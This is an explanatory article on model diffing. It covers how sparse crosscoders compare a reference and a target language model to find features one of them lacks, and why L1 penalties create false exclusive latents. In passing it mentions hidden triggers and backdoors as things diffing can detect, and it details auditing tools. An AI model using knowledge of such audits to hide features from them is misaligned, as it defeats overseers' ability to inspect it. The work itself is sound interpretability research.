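# Model diffing and crosscoders for finding features one model lacks

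## What does it mean for a model to lack a concern, and why compare two models?

Model diffing compares the internal computations of two neural networks. A researcher runs both on the same text, records the intermediate numbers each one computes, and looks for properties of the text that only one network represents. Researchers have mostly used it to find things that training put into a model, such as a habit of flattery or a hidden trigger. In principle, it can also find something that training removed or that never developed. This matters most when the missing thing is a concern, meaning a consideration, such as harm to other people, that a model represents and that changes what it chooses to do.

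A concern that a model lacks is hard to look for. If a model flatters its users, some part of its computation produces the flattery, and an auditor with good enough tools can hope to find that part. But a model that takes no account of people outside the conversation may have no part that causes the omission.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the best-known case that a single omission could matter in *Value is Fragile* (2009). The post describes a mind that has nearly all of human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Without any malice, this mind works out one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Yudkowsky thinks that more than one omission would be this bad, though not every one, and a companion post, *In Praise of Boredom*, puts sympathy at the top of the list with boredom and consciousness. Somebody outside the mind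 has to notice the omission because, once such a value has gone, Yudkowsky writes, "there will be nothing left to want to bring it back."

That essay relies on a long series of earlier posts and contains no proof. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a narrower result. A person cares about L attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only J of them, with J < L. Resources are limited, so at the limit more of one attribute means less of another. The first theorem is that if the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an included attribute, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

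Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and values the sum of the four. The squares of the four may add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the best possible total is 20, with each at 5. A system that maximises only ad revenue and engagement quality gets about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, so the total is about 14. In their simulation the true value rose before it fell, so the omission would have looked harmless at first.

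How bad the end state is depends on how low the neglected attributes can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a designer who keeps revising the objective can do better, but the designer has to notice that something is missing before adding it. We can't tell from either argument how much harm an ordinary chatbot would do by ignoring bystanders, since both concern a machine that optimizes one fixed objective as far as it can.

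### What there is to look at

Suppose a farmer asks a model how to burn off a stubble field. Last year's version gave the steps and warned that smoke could drift across the road and blind drivers. This year's version gives only the steps, and it has stopped mentioning harm to bystanders in its answers to other questions too. We need a few concepts to ask what changed inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains most of them.

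A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a long list of numbers. Then, layer after layer, two kinds of component add their output to that list. Attention modules move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform it at each token. The numbers at any point are the model's activations, and the running total is called the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, the total after layer ℓ is

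h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ),

where h₀ is the token's starting list.

Each such list is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. A feature is a property of the input or context that the model represents, often as a direction in that space. An activation is then roughly a weighted sum, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a feature's direction and each α is that feature's strength on the input. In last year's version, one φ might have represented "someone outside this conversation could get hurt". The sum is approximate because some features curve through the space or spread over several directions.

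Models also seem to represent many more features than they have dimensions, by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. This hypothesis, called superposition, would explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and why nobody can list a model's features by going through its neurons one at a time.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network used to separate the overlapping directions. It turns an activation h into a much longer list z, almost all zeros, and then rebuilds an approximation ĥ from z. Standard training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises having too many nonzero entries, and λ sets the balance. Each entry of z is called a latent and has its own direction. Researchers label a latent by reading the texts that activate it. A latent is a candidate feature and may not match anything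 the model uses.

Two other common tools are probes and steering. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the model's activations. If a probe can tell dangerous smoke from harmless smoke, the activations contain that information, though the model may never use it. A probe's failure is only weak evidence that the information is missing, and Barez and colleagues list "not encoded, because the probe scored badly" among the conclusions that researchers should not draw. Steering means adding a direction to the activations, or subtracting it, and observing how the output changes. If adding the bystander direction brings back the warning about drivers, that is evidence that the direction influences what the model writes.

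### Three conditions that look alike

One possibility is that the stubble model lacks the feature. In that case, it doesn't compute, in any form that its later layers could use, that somebody outside the conversation might get hurt, and rephrasing the question won't bring the warning back.

The feature could also be suppressed, meaning that the model still computes it, or could easily be made to, but it no longer shows in the output. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), for example, models that had learned never to say a certain word still carried a recoverable trace of it in their activations. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) further trained a model on text that no longer used some of a grammar's rules. The share of deleted rules in the model's own text fell quickly, from about half to nearly zero, but its internal representation of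 them began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training. Rules of grammar are much simpler than regard for bystanders, so the ratio between the two timescales may not carry over. Still, the result suggests that suppression and absence can be early and late stages of one process, and that a model that has only recently stopped expressing a feature probably still represents it.

The remaining possibility is that the feature is re-encoded, meaning the model computes it along another direction, as a combination of several directions, at another layer or at another token. For example, last year's version may have represented the danger at the word "smoke", while this year's does so only at the end of the question. An auditor who checks only the old location finds nothing, even though the model may still be acting on the feature, say by recommending a still morning without giving the reason.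 Re-encoding and suppression can happen together, since the same training can move a feature and stop it from affecting the output.

Some features seem to change direction between models. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) compared Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with the model it was made from, using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns from both models at once. Almost all the shared features pointed the same way in both models, but for a few thousand the correlation between the two directions was very low or even negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the newer model uses these old concepts in new ways, but they did not look into it in depth.

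A dictionary of latents can make such shifts look large. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), raw activations before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. The latents that an existing SAE produced from these activations differed much more. On one task, in a deep layer, their similarity fell from 0.740 after 400 training steps to 0.602 after 1,600. The paper interprets this as a substantial change that the raw similarity hides, which could be right. But latents switch on and off at thresholds, so a small change in activations can flip many of them, and an auditor who looked only at latents might report a loss where little had changed.

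### Lost, or never formed

If the feature really is absent, the next question is whether the model ever had it. Training usually has two stages. First, a base model learns to predict a huge amount of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts it on a smaller, more selective set, for instance to make a chat assistant. The stubble model may have had the bystander feature as a base model and lost it in fine-tuning, or its base model may never have seen enough text in which people worry about strangers for the feature to form.

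Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, tracked features appearing and disappearing during the first stage of training. They applied crosscoders to checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, and tested the checkpoints on subject-verb agreement. For each latent, they estimated how much switching it off would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect. The table shows three latents from Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters.

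| What the latent detects | 1 billion training tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

Comparing only the first two checkpoints in the bottom row could mislead someone into thinking that the model was losing this feature, but the feature mattered again by the end of training. The shares also measure how much a latent matters for only one task, relative to the other checkpoints. A zero means that the latent had stopped helping with verbs, but the model might still have had the feature.

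Where an auditor should look depends on whether the model lost the feature or never formed it. If the model lost it, an earlier copy should still have it, and the fault lies somewhere in the training between the two copies. If the model never formed it, every earlier copy lacks it too, so the auditor has to compare the model with a different one.

### What a second model adds

An SAE trained on one model can list only the features it finds in that model, and nobody has a complete list of the features a decent model should have to compare it against. A reference model provides a partial list. If last year's version has a latent that responds to smoke over a road and to a loose dog near a playground, the auditor can look for that feature in this year's version (the target model, which is under suspicion). This comparison can't identify a missing feature if the reference model lacks it too.

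Model diffing predates its current tools, and Lindsey and colleagues trace it to 2018 and the Clarity team at OpenAI, which studied the insides of neural networks. Chris Olah, a member of the team, pitched it as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland the next year. Many existing methods for comparing networks gave an overall similarity score, which doesn't identify the missing feature. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), a write-up of conversations with Olah, describes model diffing as a systematic way to find what differs between models at the level of concepts. More broadly, the team wanted auditors to be able to find problems without having to "get lucky". It tested itself with a game in which one researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it labelled pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles, and another had to work out the change from the network's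 internals alone.

The name "model diffing" comes from software. Programmers who review an update use a "diff" tool, which shows only the lines that changed. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) argues that nobody would read a million lines to approve an update that changed 50. At least one of Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, now includes a section on model diffing. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) argues that the approach suits fine-tuning especially well. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the first stage of training and makes more targeted changes, and many worrying behaviours first emerge there.

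A software diff marks deleted lines as well as new ones, as a search for a missing concern requires. But matching old and new versions is harder in a neural network than in code. When a programmer renames a variable, the diff shows old lines deleted and new lines added, although the program does exactly what it did before. A person reading the diff can see that only a name has changed. Re-encoding creates the same problem in a neural network, where there is no text to check for this.

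One of Anthropic's comparisons found a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B but did not find it in a DeepSeek model. Suppressing the feature made GPT-OSS-20B attempt to write out song lyrics, and amplifying it made the model treat a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich as copyrighted. These results show that the feature affects GPT-OSS-20B's behavior, but they can't show whether the DeepSeek model lacks such a feature or has it in some other form.

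### Two ways to be wrong

An auditor can declare a concern absent when the model still has it. Dumas and colleagues ran into a version of this error with Google's Gemma 2 2B. Their first crosscoder produced thousands of latents that seemed to belong only to the chat model. They then measured how much of each model's activations each latent explained, and found that most were present in both models at different strengths. Anyone who trusted the first result would have wrongly concluded that the base model lacked thousands of features. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that such findings are hypotheses that need further testing.

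The auditor can also overlook a concern that the newer model has really lost. Anthropic compares a standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that matches words too readily, translating the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation". In the stubble case, last year's model might have had separate features for harm to bystanders and harm to the user, while this year's has only the one for the user. A standard crosscoder could merge these into one shared "harm" feature, leading the auditor to conclude that nothing is missing.

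Which mistake is worse depends on the reason for looking. For someone who wants to confirm that a model no longer knows how to make a pathogen, a false report of absence is worse. With the stubble model, a false report of absence might lead to needless retraining, but overlooking a real absence means deploying a model that doesn't account for the drivers on the road.

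## How does a crosscoder separate shared features from features of one model?

An auditor with the two stubble models could train a separate SAE on each and compare the two lists of latents. But if only last year's list had a latent for harm to bystanders, it could be missing from this year's list by chance. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) note in *SharedSAE* that separately trained SAEs learn mostly different latents even when only their random starting points differ. A crosscoder learns one list of latents for both models, so the auditor doesn't have to match two lists. Ognev and colleagues call it the standard instrument of model diffing.

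### One code, two reconstructions

Lindsey and colleagues designed the crosscoder partly to follow features through the layers of a single model. The same mathematics works with two models in place of two layers.

The auditor first runs the same text through the reference model and the target model. At each token, the auditor records the activations of the reference model (hᵣ) and the target model (hₜ) at one layer, usually near the middle. A fine-tuned model normally splits text into the same tokens as its base model, so their activations can be paired token by token. Models from different developers often split text differently. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) extend each model's stretch of tokens until both stretches cover the same text. They trained their crosscoder on 100 million activation pairs, from an equal mix of web text and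 chats.

An encoder then turns each pair into one sparse code. The strength of latent j is

zⱼ = ReLU(pⱼ · hᵣ + qⱼ · hₜ + bⱼ).

Here pⱼ and qⱼ are lists of weights, one for each model, and each dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The number bⱼ shifts the total, and ReLU replaces a negative total with zero. Because each model has its own weights, the two activations don't need to be the same length. For example, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) used a small model whose activations have 960 numbers. Its crosscoder took in 1,920 numbers at a time and had 30,720 latents.

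Finally, each model gets its own decoder, which rebuilds its activation from the common code:

ĥᵣ = z₁r₁ + z₂r₂ + … + cᵣ

ĥₜ = z₁t₁ + z₂t₂ + … + cₜ

The vector rⱼ is latent j's direction in the reference model, tⱼ is its direction in the target model, and cᵣ and cₜ are constant offsets. The same zⱼ appears in both lines. If last year's model represents harm to bystanders and this year's doesn't, the latent for it still switches on, because the encoder takes activations from both models as input. But adding a multiple of tⱼ to this year's reconstruction would increase the error, because this year's activation doesn't contain that feature. Training therefore shrinks tⱼ towards zero, without anyone having to specify in advance which latents belong to which model.

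Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write the quantity that training minimises, averaged over all tokens, as

‖hᵣ − ĥᵣ‖² + ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ(‖rⱼ‖ + ‖tⱼ‖).

This loss has the same form as the SAE loss, but it has one reconstruction error for each model and includes decoder lengths in the sparsity penalty. People usually call this penalty an L1 penalty because it adds up sizes without squaring them. Σⱼ means a sum over all latents, and ‖rⱼ‖ is the length of rⱼ.

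### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

The penalty includes the decoder lengths because otherwise training could halve every strength zⱼ, double every decoder vector, and get the same reconstruction with half the penalty. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* also calls its network a crosscoder, but its loss, as written, penalizes only the strengths. Anyone comparing results between papers should check the loss first, because the way the lengths enter it affects whether exclusive latents appear at all.

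Apart from this penalty, a crosscoder is an SAE trained on the two activations concatenated, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. The penalty in an ordinary SAE would use the length of rⱼ and tⱼ joined as one vector, √(‖rⱼ‖² + ‖tⱼ‖²), while the crosscoder's penalty uses the sum of their separate lengths, ‖rⱼ‖ + ‖tⱼ‖.

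This small change matters most when one of the vectors is short. Suppose a latent is active at strength 1, ‖rⱼ‖ is 1, and the target model's activation contains only a small amount a of the feature. If tⱼ points in the feature's direction and has length τ, the squared error is (a − τ)². With separate lengths, tⱼ adds λτ to the penalty, and the best τ is a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4 and a = 0.1, the best τ is therefore zero. With the joint length, a small τ adds almost nothing to the penalty, because √(1 + τ²) is nearly flat around τ = 0. The best τ is then about 0.08, and it is above zero whenever a is.

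The joint length also reduces the penalty for sharing. Under the separate rule, a latent with length 1 in both models has a penalty of 2, the same as two latents that each have length 1 in one model. Under the joint rule, its penalty is only about 1.4, so training favors latents spread over both models. This arithmetic shows the direction of each penalty's effect but not its strength in a real model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that the joint version did not produce exclusive latents.

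Lindsey and colleagues used separate lengths in all their experiments, but they report that the joint version gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the total number of active latents. The joint version may therefore suit people who don't need to find what is specific to one model.

A crosscoder can assign a clean zero to a model that has a trace of the feature, as it did to the target model in the example above. Minder and colleagues found that the L1 penalty produces many latents that falsely appear exclusive to one model. Several newer crosscoders replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of text.

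### Two measurements for each latent

After training, the auditor can sort the latents by comparing their two decoder vectors. The relative decoder norm compares their lengths:

ρⱼ = ‖rⱼ‖ / (‖rⱼ‖ + ‖tⱼ‖).

A value near 1 means that only the reference model uses the latent, a value near 0 means that only the target model does, and 0.5 means that the latent has the same length in both. The decoder cosine compares their directions:

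cos θⱼ = (rⱼ · tⱼ) / (‖rⱼ‖ ‖tⱼ‖).

The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It is only meaningful if the models' coordinates correspond, as they roughly do for a model and its fine-tuned version. It is undefined if the two models' activations have different numbers of dimensions.

Here are three latents for the stubble models, with invented numbers and activations of just three entries.

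| Latent | Reference decoder | Target decoder | Relative decoder norm | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm work | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 1 |
| Harm to bystanders | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 0.1, 0) | 0.97 | not informative |
| Smoke | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 2, 0) | 0.50 | 0 |

The latent for farm work is shared. The latent for harm to bystanders is exclusive to last year's model, and its cosine is not very informative because the target vector is so short. The smoke latent is shared but rotated, because both models represent smoke about equally strongly but in different directions.

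Suppose the three latents have strengths 3, 1 and 2 at some token in the farmer's question. Without the offsets, the reference model's reconstruction is 3 × (2, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 3, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 2) = (6, 3, 4), and the target model's is (6, 4.1, 0). The penalty is λ × (3 × 4 + 1 × 3.1 + 2 × 4) = 23.1λ.

The second entry would mislead an auditor without a crosscoder. In last year's model, it equals 3 and measures harm to bystanders. In this year's model, it equals 4.1, and the auditor might conclude that concern about this harm had grown stronger, when nearly all of that number now comes from smoke. A crosscoder pairs features by when they are active, regardless of their direction, so it can match smoke across the two models. This handles the simplest kind of re-encoding, where a feature only changes direction.

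A shared feature can still look exclusive to one model if the two models compute it at different layers or tokens, because the crosscoder described here reads activations from one layer and one token at a time. Suppose last year's model represents the danger at the word "smoke", but this year's model does so only at the end of the question. A latent that activates at "smoke" would help reconstruct only last year's model's activations, so it could look exclusive to that model although both compute the feature. Lindsey and colleagues suggest letting the crosscoder cover several layers when it isn't clear which layers correspond, but this wouldn't help with a feature that has moved to a different token.

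### Reading the scale

Published values of this measurement are easy to misread because papers define the scale in opposite directions. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) puts the base model in the numerator, so 1 means that only the base model has the latent. For Minder and colleagues, 1 means that only the chat model has it. Their formula also differs, dividing the difference between the two lengths by the larger one and then rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1. If last year's stubble model were a base model and this year's its chat version, the bystander latent would score 0.97 on the scale used here and about 0.02 on theirs.

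Papers also use different cut-offs for calling a latent exclusive. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues require a value above 0.95 or below 0.05, so the shorter decoder vector must be less than about a nineteenth as long as the longer one. Minder and colleagues use a different scale, on which their cut-off of 0.9 for a chat-only latent lets the shorter vector be up to a fifth as long. A latent could therefore count as exclusive under the second cut-off but not the first.

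In practice, the shorter vector almost never reaches exactly zero, according to Jiralerspong and Bricken. Whether a latent counts as exclusive therefore depends on the cutoff researchers choose. When they compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B using a standard crosscoder (with BatchTopK rather than the L1 penalty), Jiralerspong and Bricken treated the 500 latents at each end of the scale as exclusive. The average relative norm was 0.888 at the Llama end and 0.165 at the Qwen end. At those values, the shorter vector is about an eighth as long as the other at the Llama end and about a fifth as long at the Qwen end.

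The middle of the scale can shift too. In the Gemma models that Minder and colleagues studied, the chat model had larger activations overall, which moved even the shared latents towards its end of the scale. Larger activations can also give one model too much influence over which latents switch on, so Ognev and colleagues rescale each model's contribution in their shared dictionary. An auditor who skips such checks might mistake an overall difference in activation size for evidence that one model has partly lost many features.

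### The first comparison

Lindsey and colleagues published the first crosscoder comparison of two models in an October 2024 note. They asked readers to treat it like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. Their crosscoder had 1 million latents and read the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. When they plotted the relative decoder norms, the latents fell into three obvious clusters: base model only, fine-tuned model only, and shared. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, so about 99% of the latents were exclusive to neither model.

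The base-only cluster is the important one for finding a concern that a model lost during fine-tuning. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that exclusive latents would indicate features "learned, or forgotten, during finetuning". Some of the base-only latents represented conversations between a human and an assistant that conflicted with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. One responded to dialogues with a smartphone assistant, and a company might understandably train a model not to imitate an older kind of assistant. If fine-tuning had removed regard for bystanders, a latent for that regard would belong in the same cluster.

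Lindsey and colleagues said that they had cherry-picked these examples and that most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable. They often found clearly interpretable ones, though, when they started from particular tokens of interest and looked at which latents were active there. The low interpretability is a more serious problem for an auditor searching for unknown losses, who has to read through the whole base-only cluster and could miss a lost concern if most of the latents make no sense.

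"Forgotten" may also be too strong a word. A short decoder vector for the fine-tuned model shows that when the latent is active, it contributes little to reconstructing that model's activations. Fine-tuning could have removed the feature or changed when it is active. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give refusals as an example. A base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, while the fine-tuned model has a similar feature that also depends on what the human asked. The crosscoder might then learn a separate latent for each model, as if fine-tuning had removed one feature and added another.

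Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning revises existing features. When comparing real models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found almost the same number of latents exclusive to each model, and the interpretable ones responded to similar contexts, such as chatbot behavior. If fine-tuning deleted some features and added others, there would be no obvious reason for the numbers to match. To check whether the method forces a match, they generated artificial activations with a known set of exclusive features, and the numbers of exclusive latents followed the true proportions. When they instead generated features that were often active in one model but not the other at the same moment, the crosscoder produced matching exclusive latents for both models.

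This makes revision plausible for the real models but doesn't prove it. Training the crosscoder without any chat transcripts reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the split between the two models stayed just as even, so an excess of chat data doesn't seem to explain the symmetry. An open replication by other researchers didn't find the symmetry. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey published in September 2026, still treats the matching numbers as unexplained.

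The shared cluster is also worth searching because it included the few thousand latents that changed direction between the two models, a substantial number compared with the eight to ten thousand exclusive ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, where most cosines were close to 1 and a broad tail extended below zero. The latents in the tail often responded to a single token in a specific context, while many of the exclusive latents fired in seemingly unrelated contexts. In the researchers' artificial data, rotating the shared features by a larger angle made the tail longer, which supports reading these latents as features that both models have but use differently.

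If the latent for harm to bystanders were in this tail, its relative decoder norm would be about 0.5, so no list of exclusive latents would include it. The model could still have stopped warning people about the road. Later layers might still read the old direction, which no longer carries the feature, or fine-tuning might have adjusted them to read the new one. The crosscoder can't show which, because it describes only the activations at its own layer. The auditor could find out more by steering this year's model along tⱼ.

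## Why does a crosscoder call a feature exclusive when both models have it?

Suppose the crosscoder for the two stubble models produces a latent for harm to bystanders, and the latent's decoder length in this year's model is exactly zero. Fine-tuning may still not have removed the feature. Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with an L1 penalty and found that most of the features that seemed new in a chat model were not new. They traced the errors to two effects of the penalty, Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling. The same mathematics applies to features that seem lost.

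### How a weak feature shrinks to nothing

Complete Shrinkage happens when one model represents a feature more weakly than the other. If a latent fires at strength 1 and a model's activation contains the feature at strength s, minimising the squared error plus the penalty, (s − d)² + λd, gives the decoder length

d = max(0, s − λ/2).

The penalty subtracts the same amount, λ/2, from every decoder length, so a strong feature loses a small share of its length and a weak one can lose all of it. In the table below, λ is 0.5 and the feature has strength 1.0 in last year's model, where its decoder length is 0.75.

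| Strength in this year's model | Decoder length in this year's model | Relative norm from the true strengths | Relative norm from the crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

In the bottom row, this year's model still has the feature at a fifth of its old strength, but the crosscoder gives the same result as if the feature were gone. Later layers might still be able to use a signal that weak. The penalty also exaggerates the milder differences in the middle rows.

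The lost 0.2 ends up in the crosscoder's reconstruction error for this year's model, so a researcher can look for it there. In real training, a latent fires at many strengths and the other latents adjust around it, so λ/2 only roughly predicts where the cut falls. Ordinary SAEs shrink their latents too, but the shrinkage does more harm in a crosscoder because people use the lengths to compare the models.

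### One concept, two latents

Latent Decoupling can happen even if both models represent a feature equally strongly. In Minder and colleagues' illustration, a concept has the same direction in both models, but the models use it in only partly overlapping sets of contexts. Suppose both stubble models represent harm to bystanders when smoke drifts over a road, but only last year's model represents it for a loose dog near a playground, and only this year's model represents it for a drone above a crowd.

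A readable dictionary would have a shared latent for smoke, one exclusive to last year's model for dogs, and one exclusive to this year's model for drones. But the crosscoder can reconstruct the activations just as well with two latents. One fires on smoke and dogs and reconstructs only the activations of last year's model, while the other fires on smoke and drones and reconstructs only those of this year's model.

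The penalty is also the same because it counts each model's decoder length separately. The version with two latents even leaves room in the dictionary for something else. An auditor who looked at the latent from last year's model would see smoke over a road among its top examples and wrongly conclude that this year's model doesn't represent that danger.

BatchTopK removes the cause of both problems, at least in theory. For a batch of n tokens, it ranks every firing of every latent by zⱼ(‖rⱼ‖ + ‖tⱼ‖), keeps the n × k largest and sets the rest to zero. The loss no longer penalises length, so it doesn't push short but useful decoder vectors to zero. A shared latent for the smoke also becomes preferable to two separate ones, because it takes up one of the n × k places instead of two. The dictionary still needs room for the third latent.

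### Measuring what the other model still has

Minder and colleagues developed a check called Latent Scaling. It measures how much of the latent is in the second model's activations, without using the decoder length learned for that model.

For a latent that seems exclusive to the reference model, the auditor takes its direction r and its strength zᵢ at each token i. The next step is to find the multiplier β that best fits the latent's contribution to a set of vectors yᵢ, by minimising

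Σᵢ ‖βzᵢr − yᵢ‖².

Expanding the square and setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = Σᵢ zᵢ(r · yᵢ) / (‖r‖² Σᵢ zᵢ²).

If the vectors contain the latent's whole contribution, β is 1. If they contain none of it, β is 0.

To detect Complete Shrinkage, the auditor sets yᵢ to the part of a model's activation that all the *other* latents fail to explain. Fitting β once for each model and dividing gives the error ratio:

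error ratio = β for the target model's error / β for the reference model's error.

In the bottom row of the table, β is 0.2/0.75, or about 0.27, for this year's model and 1.0/0.75, or about 1.33, for last year's. The error ratio is therefore 0.2, the true ratio of the two strengths. Shrinkage in r affects both fits equally, so it cancels in the division.

For Latent Decoupling, yᵢ is the crosscoder's full reconstruction of a model's activation:

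reconstruction ratio = β for the target model's reconstruction / β for the reference model's reconstruction.

Suppose the latent from last year's model fires equally strongly on four texts, and this year's model represents the same concept on three of them. Another latent reconstructs the concept for this year's model on those three texts, so the error ratio is 0 and doesn't show that both models have it. The reconstruction ratio, however, is 0.75.

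Minder and colleagues tested latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model, so their ratios divide the base model's value by the chat model's. Their paper's main text prints the base model's multiplier as both numerator and denominator of the reconstruction ratio, which would always give 1, but the appendix definitions make the intended form clear.

Even a truly exclusive latent can have a reconstruction ratio above zero, because other latents may point partly in its direction. Minder and colleagues therefore used shared latents for comparison and set a looser limit for this ratio. They counted a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5. The shrunken feature in the table has an error ratio of exactly 0.2, so it would narrowly fail, but it would pass at 0.19. Passing therefore means the second model has much less of the feature,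 and possibly none.

Latent Scaling also tests the second model only along the first model's direction. If this year's model had re-encoded harm to bystanders in a direction perpendicular to the old one, both ratios could be close to zero.

### The comparison on Gemma

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Both read layer 13 of 26, had 73,728 latents and used about 100 of them per token. They sorted the latents by decoder length and got these counts. The remaining latents fell between the cut-offs.

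| Latents | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder failed the Latent Scaling test. Some had error ratios of about 0.5, and many had reconstruction ratios in the same range as those of shared latents. The chat-only latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder had error ratios close to zero, and their reconstruction ratios didn't overlap with those of shared latents.

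A crosscoder could avoid false exclusives just by labelling fewer latents exclusive, so Minder and colleagues also tested the 3,176 BatchTopK latents whose decoder lengths most favoured the chat model. More of these than of the L1 latents passed at every threshold they tried. BatchTopK had therefore found more real differences, although few were one-sided enough to meet the usual cut-off for decoder length. Decoder length was also a better guide to real differences in the BatchTopK crosscoder than in the L1 one, correlating at 0.87 with the error ratio and 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio.

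Many of the surviving latents were interpretable. One responded to a request for bomb-making instructions but not to a remark about disliking French people, while another did the reverse. When the researchers added the first latent's direction to the chat model's activations, the model said it couldn't provide instructions for making cheese at home, but then described the process anyway. In the L1 crosscoder, the chat-only latents with the worst ratios were the hardest to interpret.

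The same pattern appeared in two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and in a Gemma crosscoder that Connor Kissane and colleagues had published in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024). That crosscoder had only 16,384 latents, of which 265 were chat-only and 98 base-only. Many of the chat-only latents showed signs of shrinkage or decoupling, but some were clearly distinct.

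Kissane and colleagues may have found few chat-only latents in that replication partly because of how they formatted their chats. They used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels because Gemma's official chat template often broke the base model. In Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. An auditor who leaves these tokens out may miss features that one of the models computes there.

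Kassem and colleagues and *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) both adopted BatchTopK because of the problems with L1.

Crosscoders with BatchTopK still label some shared concepts as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken found this when they tested them on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. On Llama and Qwen, they trained a separate linear map to translate a latent's direction from one model to the other, steered both models, and had a language model judge how much the effects differed. Many of the standard crosscoder's most one-sided latents had the same effect in both models. But some of those latents were not very one-sided in absolute terms, so the result is better evidence about the cut-off than about latents with a decoder length near zero.

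Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, found another reason to distrust such rankings. They compared a small Qwen model with a version trained to use software tools, and labelled as exclusive the 10% of latents that leaned most towards the trained version. If these latents formed a distinct group, most of their nearest neighbours by decoder direction should have belonged to it too. Only about 16% did, compared with about 10% expected by chance, so the one-sided latents evidently didn't have a separate set of directions. But a fixed 10% could include many nearly balanced latents, and similar directions don't prove that both models have the same feature.

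### Do the exclusive latents affect behavior?

Latent Scaling measures how much of a feature a model's activations contain, which may have little to do with what the model writes. Minder and colleagues therefore also ran a causal test. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the contributions that a chosen set of latents makes in the chat model, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then compared the resulting next-token predictions with those of the unmodified chat model using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ.

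They did this on 512 conversations and looked closely at the start of each response, where the two models differ most. They skipped the first token and averaged over the next nine. The baseline was the base model's activation with nothing added.

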